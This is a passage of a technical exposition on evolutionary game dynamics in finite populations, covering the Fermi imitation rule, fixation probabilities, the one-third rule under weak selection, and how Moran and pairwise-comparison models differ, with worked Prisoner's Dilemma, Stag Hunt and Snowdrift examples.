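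Some rules are stricter than both. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes "imitate if better", in which individuals copy anyone who earned more, and the economist Karl Schlag's proportional imitation, in which the chance of copying also grows with the gap. Under both rules, nobody copies someone who earned less. Wu and colleagues note that a strategy's chance of taking over is then either 0 or 1. When payoffs are equal, nobody copies anyone, so there is no neutral drift and no baseline of 1/N. The 1/N comparison therefore assumes that individuals sometimes copy others who do no better than themselves, which has to be checked against the experiments.

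### From products to sums

The general formula in the previous section needs only γ_j, the odds that the next change is a loss for A rather than a gain. Write Δ_j for π_A − π_B when there are j A individuals. Under the Fermi rule,

T⁺_j = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ_j))

T⁻_j = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(βΔ_j))

The chance of drawing one A and one B in the right order is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we divide:

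γ_j = (1 + exp(−βΔ_j)) / (1 + exp(βΔ_j)) = exp(−βΔ_j)

The last step works because the numerator is exactly exp(−βΔ_j) times the denominator. In the reading group, the odds are 7.9/13.1, or exp(−0.5).

Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, so the products in the general formula become sums:

γ_1γ_2⋯γ_k = exp(−β(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k))

The Moran process with exponential fitness has the same γ_j as the Fermi rule. The lone stag hunter of the previous section, who took over a group of ten with probability 4.1%, therefore has the same chance under that rule. With linear fitness, each γ_j is a fraction and the product does not simplify in this way.

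The payoff difference is linear in the number j of A individuals, so we can write it as Δ_j = uj + v. The sum in the exponent is then uk(k + 1)/2 + vk.

If u is zero, A's advantage is v at every count and every γ_j equals exp(−βv). This is the previous section's case of constant relative fitness, with r = exp(βv):

φ_k = (1 − exp(−βvk)) / (1 − exp(−βvN))

Game theorists call this case "equal gains from switching" because switching from B to A changes an individual's payoff by the same amount whoever the partner is.

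If u is not zero, the sum has no exact closed form, and Traulsen and colleagues replaced it with an integral. Their result is

φ_k = (erf(ξ_k) − erf(ξ_0)) / (erf(ξ_N) − erf(ξ_0)), with ξ_k = √(β/(2u)) × (uk + v)

The error function, erf, measures the area under a bell curve between its centre and a given point. In a coordination game, where u is positive, the amount by which each additional A individual raises the chance of a takeover follows a bell curve centred on the tipping point. The formula divides the area under this curve from 0 to k by the area from 0 to N.

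The bell curve's standard deviation is 1/√(βu) individuals, so it narrows as selection strengthens. When it is narrow, adding one A individual changes φ_k a lot near the tipping point and hardly at all elsewhere. As β approaches zero, the curve becomes flat between 0 and N, so each additional A individual raises φ_k by the same amount, and φ_k returns to k/N.

In a coexistence game, u is negative and the curve turns upside down, so additional A individuals matter least near the equilibrium and most near the ends. The formula still works, although ξ_k becomes an imaginary number. The follow-up paper, *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007), shows that the imaginary parts cancel, leaving an ordinary probability.

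The integral approximates the exact sum, with an error that shrinks like 1/N². It is very accurate when fixation is reasonably likely and less accurate when fixation is rare. In the Stag Hunt described below, with 20 players and β = 0.1, the integral gives a fixation probability of 32.7% for ten initial cooperators, and the exact sum gives 32.6%. For a single cooperator, the integral gives 3.4 in a million and the exact sum gives 2.9 in a million.

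The Fermi rule also simplifies the ratio ρ_B/ρ_A, the product of all the γ_j, to exp(−β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_{N−1})). The sign of the sum determines which strategy is the better invader, and β affects only how much better it is. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a large population A is the better invader whenever x* is below 1/2, whatever the selection strength.

### Twenty players in three dilemmas

Traulsen and colleagues tested their formulas in a population of 20 players on three games, which used the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 4 in different orders. Each player's payoff was the sum over its games with all 19 others.

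The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma used above. With j cooperators, each cooperator earns 3(j − 1) + (20 − j), or 2j + 17, and each defector earns 4j + 2(19 − j), or 2j + 38. Defectors earn 21 more for every j, so the closed form without frequency dependence is exact. It gives the following chances.

| β | One cooperator takes over | Ten cooperators take over | One defector takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
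| 0 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.36% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 1.4 in a billion | 0.003% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 4 in 10¹⁸ | 8 in 10 billion | 88% |

At β = 0.01, a single defector fails to take over four times out of five, but it is still about 54 times as likely to succeed as a single cooperator. Cooperators need at least 17 of the 20 places to have better than even odds of taking over.

In the Stag Hunt, a player receives 4 if both players cooperate, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating with a defector. In a population of 20, the replicator equation puts the tipping point at half the population, or 10 cooperators. The actual tipping point is 11, because players do not play against themselves. With ten cooperators and ten defectors, each cooperator's total payoff is 46 and each defector's is 48.

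Under neutrality, 8 cooperators take over with probability 40% and 14 with probability 70%. These chances are 33% and 72% at β = 0.01, 17% and 83% at β = 0.05, and 9% and 91% at β = 0.1. With 11 cooperators, the chance stays at about one half at all these values of β. As β grows without limit, the curve of takeover probability against the starting number of cooperators becomes a step, and the outcome depends only on which side of the tipping point the population starts.

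In the Snowdrift game used here, a defector gets 4 against a cooperator, two cooperators get 3 each, a cooperator gets 2 against a defector, and two defectors get 1 each. These payoffs give an equilibrium at 9 cooperators in a population of 20. The exact sum gives the following probabilities that cooperation takes over.

| Initial cooperators | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
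| 5 | 25% | 14% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 15% | 2.4% |
| 15 | 75% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 95% | 49% | 16% |

When cooperators start as a quarter to three-quarters of the population, their exact number hardly affects the fixation probability. Traulsen and colleagues report that this plateau is at about 15% for β = 0.05 and about 2% for β = 0.1. As in the previous section's coexistence games, the population first settles near the mixture, which removes the influence of its starting point.

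The plateau falls because, from 9 cooperators, the population needs 11 net steps against selection to become all-cooperating and only 9 to become all-defecting. Stronger selection makes both states harder to reach, but it has a larger effect on the longer route.

A single cooperator is therefore more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant at β = 0.05 and less likely at β = 0.1, although the payoffs are the same. As β increases between these values, its chance of establishing the mixture rises from about 50% to about 80%, but the chance that the mixture then ends in full cooperation falls much faster. Whether selection favours the cooperator by the 1/N criterion thus depends on β as well as the payoffs in this game.

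These probabilities also don't show how long a population takes to become uniform, which can be very long even with 20 players. In the 2007 paper's Snowdrift game, where getting home is worth 1 and shovelling costs 0.5, a population that started with one shoveller took billions of steps on average at β = 1.

For each simulated starting number and selection strength, Traulsen and colleagues ran 10,000 independent simulations and counted the share that ended in full cooperation. The results matched the theoretical curves. With 10,000 runs, the estimate of a true 15% chance is typically accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and a single cooperator at β = 0.01 in the Prisoner's Dilemma would win about 36 runs, give or take 6. Chances of one in a billion are too small to test this way, so only the formula supports them.

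The simulated players followed the Fermi rule that the formulas assume, so the agreement between simulations and formulas confirms the algebra and the replacement of sums by integrals, even at N = 20. It is not evidence that any real population copies this way.

### What a value of β means

A value of β has no meaning without the payoff scale. β times a payoff difference must be a pure number, so β is measured per unit of payoff. If an experimenter converts payoffs from euros to cents, β must become 100 times smaller to describe the same behavior. The inverse of β, K, is easier to interpret because it is the payoff gap at which a copier adopts a better-paid strategy 73% of the time and a worse-paid one 27% of the time.

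Some papers report K and others β. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026) uses K = 0.1 and notes that this corresponds to β = 10, so a small K can describe the same strong selection as a large β.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, point out that multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves best replies and equilibria unchanged. In a finite population with fixed β, however, it makes selection ten times as strong.

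In their own Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating against a defector earns 4 points less than defecting. With β = 0.1, a defector who compares these two results copies the cooperator with probability 40%. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 lowers this probability to 1.8%, and dividing the original payoffs by 100 raises it to 49.9%. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change it, because the Fermi rule depends only on payoff differences.

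Summing payoffs instead of averaging them has the same effect as changing their scale. In a population where everyone meets everyone else, each individual's total is N − 1 times its average, so using totals is equivalent to using averages with β multiplied by N − 1. In the 20-player Prisoner's Dilemma, β = 0.01 with summed payoffs is the same as β = 0.19 with averaged ones. If β stays at 0.01 and payoffs are averaged, the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators shrinks from 21 to 1.1. A single cooperator then takes over with probability 4.5% and a single defector with probability 5.5%, both close to the neutral 5%.

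At β = 0.01, which Traulsen and colleagues call very weak selection, a single cooperator is 14 times less likely to take over than under drift alone. This is because selection acts on a payoff gap of 21 at each of the 19 cooperator counts where both strategies are present. The weak-selection limit requires the payoff effect to be small over the whole takeover, not just in one comparison.

The choice between summed and averaged payoffs matters most when a study varies the population size. If payoffs are summed and β stays fixed, selection is stronger in larger populations. With 100 players in the same Prisoner's Dilemma and β = 0.01, a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.6% if payoffs are averaged, compared with 1% under neutral drift. If payoffs are summed, the probability is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. With summed payoffs, the difference between the populations of 20 and 100 is therefore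 largely an effect of stronger selection.

On a network, individuals have different numbers of partners, so no single factor converts summed payoffs into averages. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) notes that summing payoffs favours well-connected individuals, since many small payoffs can exceed a few large ones. Choosing between sums and averages therefore changes who is successful as well as how strongly success counts. When everyone plays about the same number of games, it is enough to rescale the selection strength. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* describes a model that divides the selection strength by the average number of games, so that the strength per game is always 1.

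A fitted β also reflects influences other than the wish to imitate success. Traulsen and colleagues reported in 2007 that chance in how individuals evaluate payoffs lowers the effective selection strength, so a population that judges payoffs inaccurately behaves like one that cares less about them. Reluctance to change raises the effective strength, because individuals switch strategies less often but a larger share of their switches follow the payoffs. Wu and colleagues discuss a copying rule with a constant, α, that lowers the chance of copying at every payoff gap. If α is 2, individuals copy an equally successful individual only 12% of the time instead of 50%, yet weak selection acts 1.76 times as strongly as under the Fermi rule with the same β.

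## Near-neutral competition and the one-third rule

When selection is weak enough, a lone newcomer's chance of taking over differs from the neutral value 1/N by an amount proportional to the selection strength β. In a coordination game, a newcomer earns less than the residents until its strategy's share of the population passes the tipping point x*. Under weak selection in a large population, it is still more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer when x* is below one third.

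### The first-order formula

Under the Fermi rule, a single A takes over with probability

φ_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} exp(−βS_k)), with S_k = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k

where Δ_j is A's payoff advantage when there are j A individuals. If every βS_k is small, exp(−βS_k) is close to 1 − βS_k. The denominator is then close to N − βT, where T is the sum of all the S_k, and 1/(N − βT) is close to 1/N + βT/N².

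The advantage Δ_1 is part of all N − 1 of the running totals S_k, Δ_2 is part of all but one, and Δ_j is part of N − j of them. Therefore

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} (N − j)Δ_j

In a population of 100, the payoff gap at a count of one A counts 99 times as much as the gap at 99.

Because Δ_j is linear in j, its weighted average equals its value at the weighted average count. With weights N − j, that count is (N + 1)/3, and the weights add up to N(N − 1)/2. The formula becomes

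φ_1 ≈ 1/N + β × (N − 1)/(2N) × (A's payoff advantage at a count of (N + 1)/3)

Weak selection thus favours a lone A exactly when A would earn more than B with about a third of the population playing A. In a large population, this reads

φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (β/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d)

In a coordination game, A earns more only when its frequency is above x*, so a single A newcomer has a fixation probability above 1/N if x* is below 1/3. In a coexistence game, A earns more only when its frequency is below x*, so x* must be above 1/3 for the newcomer's fixation probability to exceed 1/N.

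Nowak and colleagues found this rule for the Moran process and also gave the condition for a population of any size:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

With the standard payoffs, the condition implies that tit-for-tat is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors only if partners play, on average, more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four and 3 in a large one. With ten rounds, the population needs at least four members.

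### Where the third comes from

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explained the one-third threshold by counting whom individuals meet during an invasion attempt. In the Moran process without selection, in a population of N, a newcomer's type has j members for N/j steps on average. In most steps an individual replaces another of its own type, so the count stays the same. The count changes with probability 2j(N − j)/N² per step, so the population leaves count j on average 2(N − j)/N times. In a population of 100, that is 1.98 times at a count of one, once at 50 and 0.02 times at 99.

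These numbers are proportional to the weights N − j in the formula. If we count opponents only at the moments when the population changes, both A and B individuals meet B about twice as often as they meet A. Over an average attempt by A to take over the population, A therefore earns (a + 2b)/3 and B earns (c + 2d)/3. Weak selection barely alters the path, so it helps the newcomer A if A's average is higher than B's and hinders it if A's average is lower.

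The one-third average covers all invasion attempts, and in a population of 100, 99% of neutral attempts fail. In those that succeed, the population spends N steps on average at each count of A, and the average share of A at the steps where the count changes is one half. An invader therefore meets its own kind half the time in successful attempts, compared with a third of the time across all attempts.

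The weights still apply when the payoff gap isn't a straight line, but the gap at one third no longer determines whether weak selection favours A. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that it does if (1 − x) times the payoff gap at share x, averaged over all x from 0 to 1, is positive. Games with more than two players usually have curved gaps. For three-player games, *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) gives a condition that weights a player's payoff by 3 against two Bs, 2 against one A and one B, and 1 against two As. A must have the higher weighted total. Such a game can have two interior equilibria, and the position of either one alone doesn't determine whether A meets this condition.

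### Two meanings of "favoured by selection"

The 1/N test compares a lone A with a neutral newcomer. A head-to-head test asks instead whether ρ_A is greater than ρ_B, that is, whether A invades B more easily than B invades A. Swapping the roles of the strategies in the large-population formula gives ρ_B ≈ 1/N + (β/6)(d + 2c − b − 2a), and subtracting gives

ρ_A − ρ_B ≈ (β/2)(a + b − c − d)

So A wins the head-to-head test if it is risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more than B against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy. In a coordination game this holds when x* is below 1/2, and the two tests disagree whenever x* lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

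| x* in a coordination game | ρ_A | ρ_B | Better invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | above 1/N | below 1/N | A |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | below 1/N | below 1/N | A |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | below 1/N | below 1/N | B |
| above 2/3 | below 1/N | above 1/N | B |

In a game with x* = 0.4, if both kinds of newcomer appear occasionally, the population will spend more time all-A than all-B, because ρ_B/ρ_A is below 1. Yet a lone A takes over less often than a neutral newcomer would. Whether selection favours A therefore depends on whether ρ_A is compared with ρ_B or with the fixation probability of a neutral newcomer.

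In a coexistence game with x* between 1/3 and 2/3, a single mutant of either strategy has a fixation probability above 1/N, because each strategy does well while it is rare. Because of this ambiguity, Pires and Broom (2026) report both probabilities in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*. They say that selection favours cooperation only if the fixation probability of a lone cooperator is above 1/N and that of a lone defector is below it. They call the case where both are above 1/N instability, and the case where neither is bi-stability.

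### Evolutionary stability with a finite N

The 1/N test also changes what it means for a strategy to be stable. The classical definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes an infinite population. Nowak and colleagues proposed two conditions for a population of N, and called a strategy that meets both ESS_N:

- A lone A has lower fitness than the B individuals around it, which means b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2).
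- A lone A takes over with probability below 1/N. Under weak selection, this is the inequality for tit-for-tat above with the sign reversed.

In a population of two, both conditions reduce to b < c, because the only possible contest is between one A and one B. A dominated strategy can be stable in a small population, because an individual there gains almost as much from lowering a rival's payoff as from raising its own. In one example, B dominates A, but only A is ESS_N in populations of up to 17. Both strategies are ESS_N in populations of 18 to 21, and only B is from 22 upward.

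In a large population the conditions become b < d and x* > 1/3. The classical definition requires only b < d, or b = d with B doing better against A than A does against itself, so a strategy can satisfy it and still be replaced by a single mutant more often than under neutral drift. Taylor and colleagues count eight selection scenarios for two strategies in a finite population, compared with three in an infinite one. The same payoffs can produce several of these scenarios as N changes.

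Nowak and colleagues also showed that a single A can replace a classically stable B about half the time if selection is weak and two As who meet earn an enormous payoff. The lone A has about a one-half chance of copying itself before it dies, however large the population, and the pair then almost surely takes over. But if the payoffs and selection strength stay fixed as N grows, the chance of A replacing B falls to zero.

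### One game at several selection strengths

A coordination game with a = 4, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2 has x* = 1/4. In a population of 100 with averaged payoffs, A's advantage at count j is (4j − 102)/99, which is negative up to j = 25 and positive from j = 26. The running totals of this advantage are S_k = 2k(k − 50)/99. Using these in the exact sum gives the following fixation probabilities, shown next to the first-order estimate.

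| β | N × β | One A takes over | First-order estimate | One B takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.12% | 1.16% | 0.42% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1.18% | 1.33% | 0.17% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.09% | 1.82% | 0.008% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.76% | 2.63% | 0.00004% |

With the same payoffs and population, selection favours a lone A at β = 0.01 and opposes it at β = 0.1. By Nowak and colleagues' definition, B is thus evolutionarily stable at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.01. A's fixation probability peaks at about 1.2% and falls back to 1% near β = 0.064. Gokhale and Traulsen report that a fixation probability can have at most one peak or trough as selection strengthens. A remains the better invader at every β > 0, because the ratio ρ_B/ρ_A is exp(−98β).

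The reversal comes from the running totals S_k, which fall to −12.6 at k = 25, return to zero at k = 50 and rise to 98 at k = 99. Their average is 16.5, so A gains when β is tiny and every total counts in proportion to its size. But the exact formula adds up the terms exp(−βS_k), and a positive total can lower its term from 1 to 0 at most, while a negative total can raise its term without limit. The term at k = 25 is 1.13 at β = 0.01, 3.5 at β = 0.1 and about 300,000 at β = 1, where a lone A succeeds once in 3.8 million attempts. As selection strengthens, A's early payoff deficit therefore comes to outweigh its later advantage.

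The same reasoning gives an upper bound on φ_1 at every selection strength. The average of a set of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so under the Fermi rule φ_1 is at most (1/N) × exp(βT/N), where T is the sum of all the S_k. If A fails the one-third condition, T is zero or negative, and the fixation probability of a lone A cannot exceed 1/N at any β. Ohtsuki and colleagues state the corresponding result for large populations and small w. They write that for selection to favour a newcomer, the starting shares from which A wins in the replicator equation must make up at least two thirds of all shares under weak selection, and nearly all of them under strong selection. An equilibrium below 1/3 is therefore necessary for selection to favour a lone A at any strength, but it is sufficient only when selection is weak.

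### N × β and the order of the limits

Whether β = 0.01 is weak selection depends on the population size. In the same game with 1,000 individuals, a lone A takes over with probability 0.077%, less than the neutral 0.1%. With ten individuals, even β = 0.1 is weak enough, and a lone A takes over with probability 11.0%, compared with the neutral 10%. The running totals grow in proportion to N, so the effect of selection depends on N × β. At N × β = 10, a lone A's probability of taking over is 76% of the neutral value in a population of 100 and 77% in a population of 1,000.

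Yu, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic*, also arrive at the product N × w. They study the probability that a population starting at one share will be at another share, x, some time later, before either strategy has taken over. Under weak selection, they find that payoffs multiply the probability expected from drift alone by a factor whose exponent is proportional to N × w.

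According to *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, no other threshold replaces 1/3 when N × w is fixed at a larger value. The size of the payoffs then matters as well as x*, because doubling every payoff is equivalent to doubling β.

An analysis that takes population size N to infinity and selection strength w to zero must specify which limit comes first. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, define both orders for the Moran process. In the wN limit, selection weakens first and then the population grows, which keeps N × w small. In the Nw limit, the population grows first, so N × w is large even though w is small.

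A newcomer with a constant fitness advantage s has a fixation probability of about 1/N + s/2 in the wN limit and about s in the Nw limit. Each approximation is accurate in its own range. With s = 0.001, the exact probability is 1.05% in a population of 100, matching the first, and 0.1% in a population of 100,000, matching the second. In both limits, selection favours this newcomer whenever s is positive.

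The two limits can give different answers for games. The one-third rule holds in the wN limit. In the Nw limit, apart from ties between payoffs, a lone A has a fixation probability above 1/N only if b > d and a + b ≥ c + d. No newcomer in a coordination game has b > d, so the one-third rule no longer holds. In a coexistence game with x* between 1/3 and 1/2, a newcomer's fixation probability exceeds 1/N in the wN limit but not in the Nw limit. The head-to-head test gives the same condition, a + b > c + d, in both limits.

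Sample and Allen stress that these orders are two extremes among infinitely many ways of combining the limits, and that a real population has one particular N and β. To use the one-third rule on such a population, we have to check that the product of N, β and the payoff differences is small.

### How far the rule extends

The one-third rule also holds outside the Moran process. Lessard and Ladret (2007), in *The probability of fixation of a single mutant*, extended it to every model in the domain of Kingman's coalescent, a standard description of how lines of descent merge when traced back in time. This domain covers populations in which no parent supplies a sizeable share of the next generation, including the bag-of-balls model, where everyone is replaced at once. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) adds two proofs based on family trees.

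Wu and colleagues found that the rescaling of β that matched the linear rule to the Fermi rule makes any two smooth pairwise-comparison rules agree up to the β² term. In the worked game, including that term changes the estimate at β = 0.01 from 1.16% to 1.12%, which matches the exact value. At β = 0.1, the estimate with that term is −1.2%, which is impossible for a probability, so agreement between models near neutrality is little evidence of how they behave under stronger selection.

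Moran processes match the Fermi rule to first order. At second order, the result usually also depends on the curvature of the function that turns payoffs into fitness, and on the payoffs themselves as well as their differences. But Moran processes with exponential fitness match the Fermi rule at every order.

The rule fails if the copying curve is flat where payoffs are equal. Wu and colleagues' example replaces the payoff gap in the Fermi formula with its cube. Individuals then barely react to small gaps, and both the β term and the β² term vanish. With cubed gaps, the weighted sum from the start of this section gives a threshold of about 0.38 instead of 1/3 for coordination games in a large population, because cubing gives more weight to the large advantage A has once it is common. The rule also fails for a Moran process in which fitness depends on the cube of the payoff.

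All these results assume a constant population size. In *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, Czuppon and Traulsen (2018) let the size vary at random, with payoffs determining how often individuals die in competition. In their model, whether a rare mutant does better than a neutral one depends on how it fares against residents. Their formula for coordination games assumes an equilibrium near one half. In that case a single mutant is less likely to fix than a neutral one whether the population size is constant or fluctuates, so the formula cannot show whether the one-third threshold still holds when the size fluctuates.

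### Is selection ever that weak?

The best argument that selection is often weak comes from genetics. Kimura's case for neutral drift implies that most changes that spread through a species make almost no difference to fitness, and Wu and colleagues point out that biologists often find one variant to be only slightly better than another. Weak selection is also convenient to test, as Ohtsuki and colleagues note. A researcher can compare payoffs when A makes up a third of a large population, instead of measuring a fixation probability over roughly N repetitions. Roughly N repetitions would be too few, because in the worked game at β = 0.01 it would take about 29,000 invasion attempts for the difference between 1.12% and 1% to reach twice its standard error.

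But Kimura's evidence concerns changes in proteins, so it does not show how much is at stake in a conflict between animals or a choice between two ways of working, and researchers tend to study behaviors whose payoffs matter. Wu and colleagues warn that weak-selection results do not generally carry over to stronger selection. Gokhale and Traulsen add that under strong selection, the finite-population stability criterion becomes the same as the classical one.

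The requirement is also harder to meet in larger populations. With 10,000 individuals and payoff gaps of about 1, β must be well below 0.0001. At β = 0.0001, a person who compares themselves with someone earning one unit more copies them with probability 50.0025%. In a group of 20, β = 0.01 already gives N × β = 0.2, and the copying probability is 50.25%. The rule is therefore most plausible in small groups, where the exact sum is also easy to calculate at any β.

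## Where the prediction depends on the model

Near neutrality, very different update rules give a lone newcomer the same chance of taking over, apart from a rescaling of β. Under stronger selection, the rules give different chances, and even the direction of selection's effect can differ. The formulas also assume two strategies, fixed payoffs and a well-mixed population of constant size. Dropping any of these assumptions can change which strategy is more likely to take over.

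### Payoff ratios and payoff differences

The odds of a loss for A, γ_j, are a ratio of two fitnesses in the Moran process, but under the Fermi rule they depend on the difference between two payoffs. *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different* (Wu, Bauer and colleagues, 2015) compares the two in a population of ten, using linear fitness, 1 + βπ, for the Moran process. In that comparison, a lone newcomer's chance of taking over at first rises with β in both models, but as β increases further, it falls to zero under the Fermi rule and rises to a positive limit in the Moran process.

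The coordination game with a = 8, b = 6, c = 1 and d = 7 behaves this way. With ten individuals and averaged payoffs, the general formula gives the following chances that a lone A reaches fixation.

| β | Fermi rule | Moran process, linear fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 21.4% |
| no limit | 0% | 21.5% |

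A lone A earns 6 while each B earns 6.33, but A earns more once there are at least two A individuals, so selection opposes A only at the first step. Under the Fermi rule, the odds against A at that step are exp(0.33β), which grow without limit as β increases. In the Moran process they are (1 + 6.33β)/(1 + 6β), which never exceed 1.06. The Moran odds also depend on the level of payoffs, not just the difference between them. Adding 10 to every payoff lowers A's fixation probability in the strong-selection limit of the Moran process from 21.5% to 15.4%, but changes nothing under the Fermi rule.

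Wu, Bauer and colleagues proved that only one pairing of a Moran process with a pairwise-comparison rule avoids such disagreements in every game and at every β. Let f turn β × payoff into fitness, and let g(z) be the probability of copying a model whose payoff, multiplied by β, is z higher than the copier's. The two processes have the same γ_j at every count, and hence the same fixation probabilities, if

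f(x)/f(y) = g(x − y)/g(y − x) for all x and y

This condition is also necessary. If A always earns one fixed amount and B always earns another, γ is the same at every count, and a lone A takes over with probability 1/(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^{N−1}). This probability falls as γ rises, so two processes give the same probability only if they have the same γ. The fixed amounts can be any numbers, so the equation must hold for all x and y.

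The right-hand side depends only on x − y, so the ratio of the two fitnesses must too. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, f(x) = f(0)exp(λx). With z = x − y, the equation becomes g(z) = exp(λz) × g(−z). If the two copying probabilities add up to one, g(−z) equals 1 − g(z), and solving for g(z) gives 1/(1 + exp(−λz)). This is the Fermi rule, and λ only rescales β.

Dropping the requirement that the probabilities add up to one allows more rules, but only mild variations. For example, if people follow the Fermi rule but ignore every second opportunity to copy, the fixation probabilities stay the same and fixation takes twice as long. A copying rule can also match the fixation probabilities under linear fitness, provided that copiers respond to both payoffs and not just to the difference between them. They must copy with probability equal to the other person's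 fitness divided by the sum of both people's fitnesses.

This matters little in genetics, because a mutant with constant relative fitness r has the same γ at every count, and some β reproduces it exactly. In a game, γ_j changes with the count, so no single β can match every value. Researchers therefore can't estimate β under the Fermi rule and use it in a Moran process with linear fitness unless selection is weak. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* shows that, beyond weak selection, some natural qualitative assumptions leave only one way to turn payoffs into fecundity. Whether people or bacteria satisfy those assumptions is an empirical question.

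### Three strategies and rare newcomers

With three or more strategies, a single count no longer describes the population, so the general formula does not apply directly. It still works if mutants (new variants) arise so rarely that each one dies out or takes over before the next appears, because the population then never contains more than two strategies at a time.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved this observation. They treat each uniform population as one state of a chain, with all-i the state in which everyone plays strategy i. The chance of moving from all-i to all-j is the chance that a j mutant appears multiplied by the chance that it takes over. As the mutation rate approaches zero, the share of time that the population spends in each uniform state approaches the long-run share in the chain. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on “Imitation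 processes with small mutations”*, gave a second proof that covers more general imitation processes.

In the long run, the population enters each state as often as it leaves it, which determines the share of time it spends in each. With two strategies and equal mutation rates, the ratio of time spent all-A to time spent all-B is ρ_A/ρ_B.

Fudenberg and Imhof's three-strategy example uses the payoffs below as fitness in a Moran process. Each entry is the row strategy's payoff against the column strategy.

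| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 earns | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 earns | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 earns | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

Every strategy is the best reply to itself, so any two form a coordination game. In a population of ten, the general formula gives these fixation probabilities.

| Lone newcomer | in all-1 | in all-2 | in all-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.44% | – | 0.33% |
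| 3 | 0.52% | 4.6% | – |

All six fixation probabilities are well below the neutral 10%, so by the 1/N test selection opposes every possible replacement. Even so, if both kinds of mutant are equally common, the population spends 71.6% of its time in all-1, 6.1% in all-2 and 22.3% in all-3. All-1 is the hardest state to leave because a mutant takes over only 0.48% of the time, compared with 3.2% in all-2 and 1.5% in all-3.

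In a population of 50, the shares of strategies 1, 2 and 3 are 8.2%, almost zero and 91.8%. Individuals do not meet themselves, so a player of strategy 3 misses a payoff of 4, while a player of strategy 1 misses a payoff of only 1. This disadvantage for strategy 3 decides the outcome in a population of ten but hardly matters in a population of 50.

The prediction also depends on relative mutation rates, even as those rates approach zero. Fudenberg and Imhof reduced the mutation rate of strategy-2 players to a hundredth of the others'. In the population of ten, the share of time when everyone played strategy 2 rose from 6.1% to 86.7%, although the fixation probabilities stayed the same. In the population of 50, it rose only to 0.4%. The most common strategy in a small group may therefore be the one whose users experiment least.

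Replacing the Moran process with the Fermi rule changes the favourite. These are the long-run shares for the same payoffs and ten individuals.

| Update rule | all-1 | all-2 | all-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran, payoffs as fitness | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| Fermi, β = 0.1 | 28.9% | 28.1% | 43.1% |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Fermi, β = 3 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 99.9% |

A lone player of strategy 3 among players of strategy 1 earns 0.1 while they earn at least 1, so it is about a tenth as fit, and the payoff gap is about 1. A lone player of strategy 1 among players of strategy 3 earns 2 while they earn 3.6, so it is a little over half as fit, and the gap is 1.6. Strategy 1 resists invasion better if individuals respond to payoff ratios, but strategy 3 does if they respond to payoff differences, so the winner here depends on which they respond to.

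### How rare is rare enough

The chain is accurate only if each mutant's lineage takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) requires a mutation rate far below 1/N² per step, which is 1 in 10,000 for 100 individuals. This threshold is roughly the inverse of the N(N − 1) steps that a neutral takeover takes. In games without coexistence, a rate below 1/(N ln N), or about 1 in 460 for 100 individuals, is low enough.

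Mutation must be far rarer in coexistence games, because their mixtures last so long. For the chain to be a safe approximation at any selection strength, the mutation rate must stay below e^(−N)/√N, which is about one mutation in two billion steps for 20 individuals. The chain can therefore approximate a Stag Hunt well but a Snowdrift game poorly at the same population size and mutation rate.

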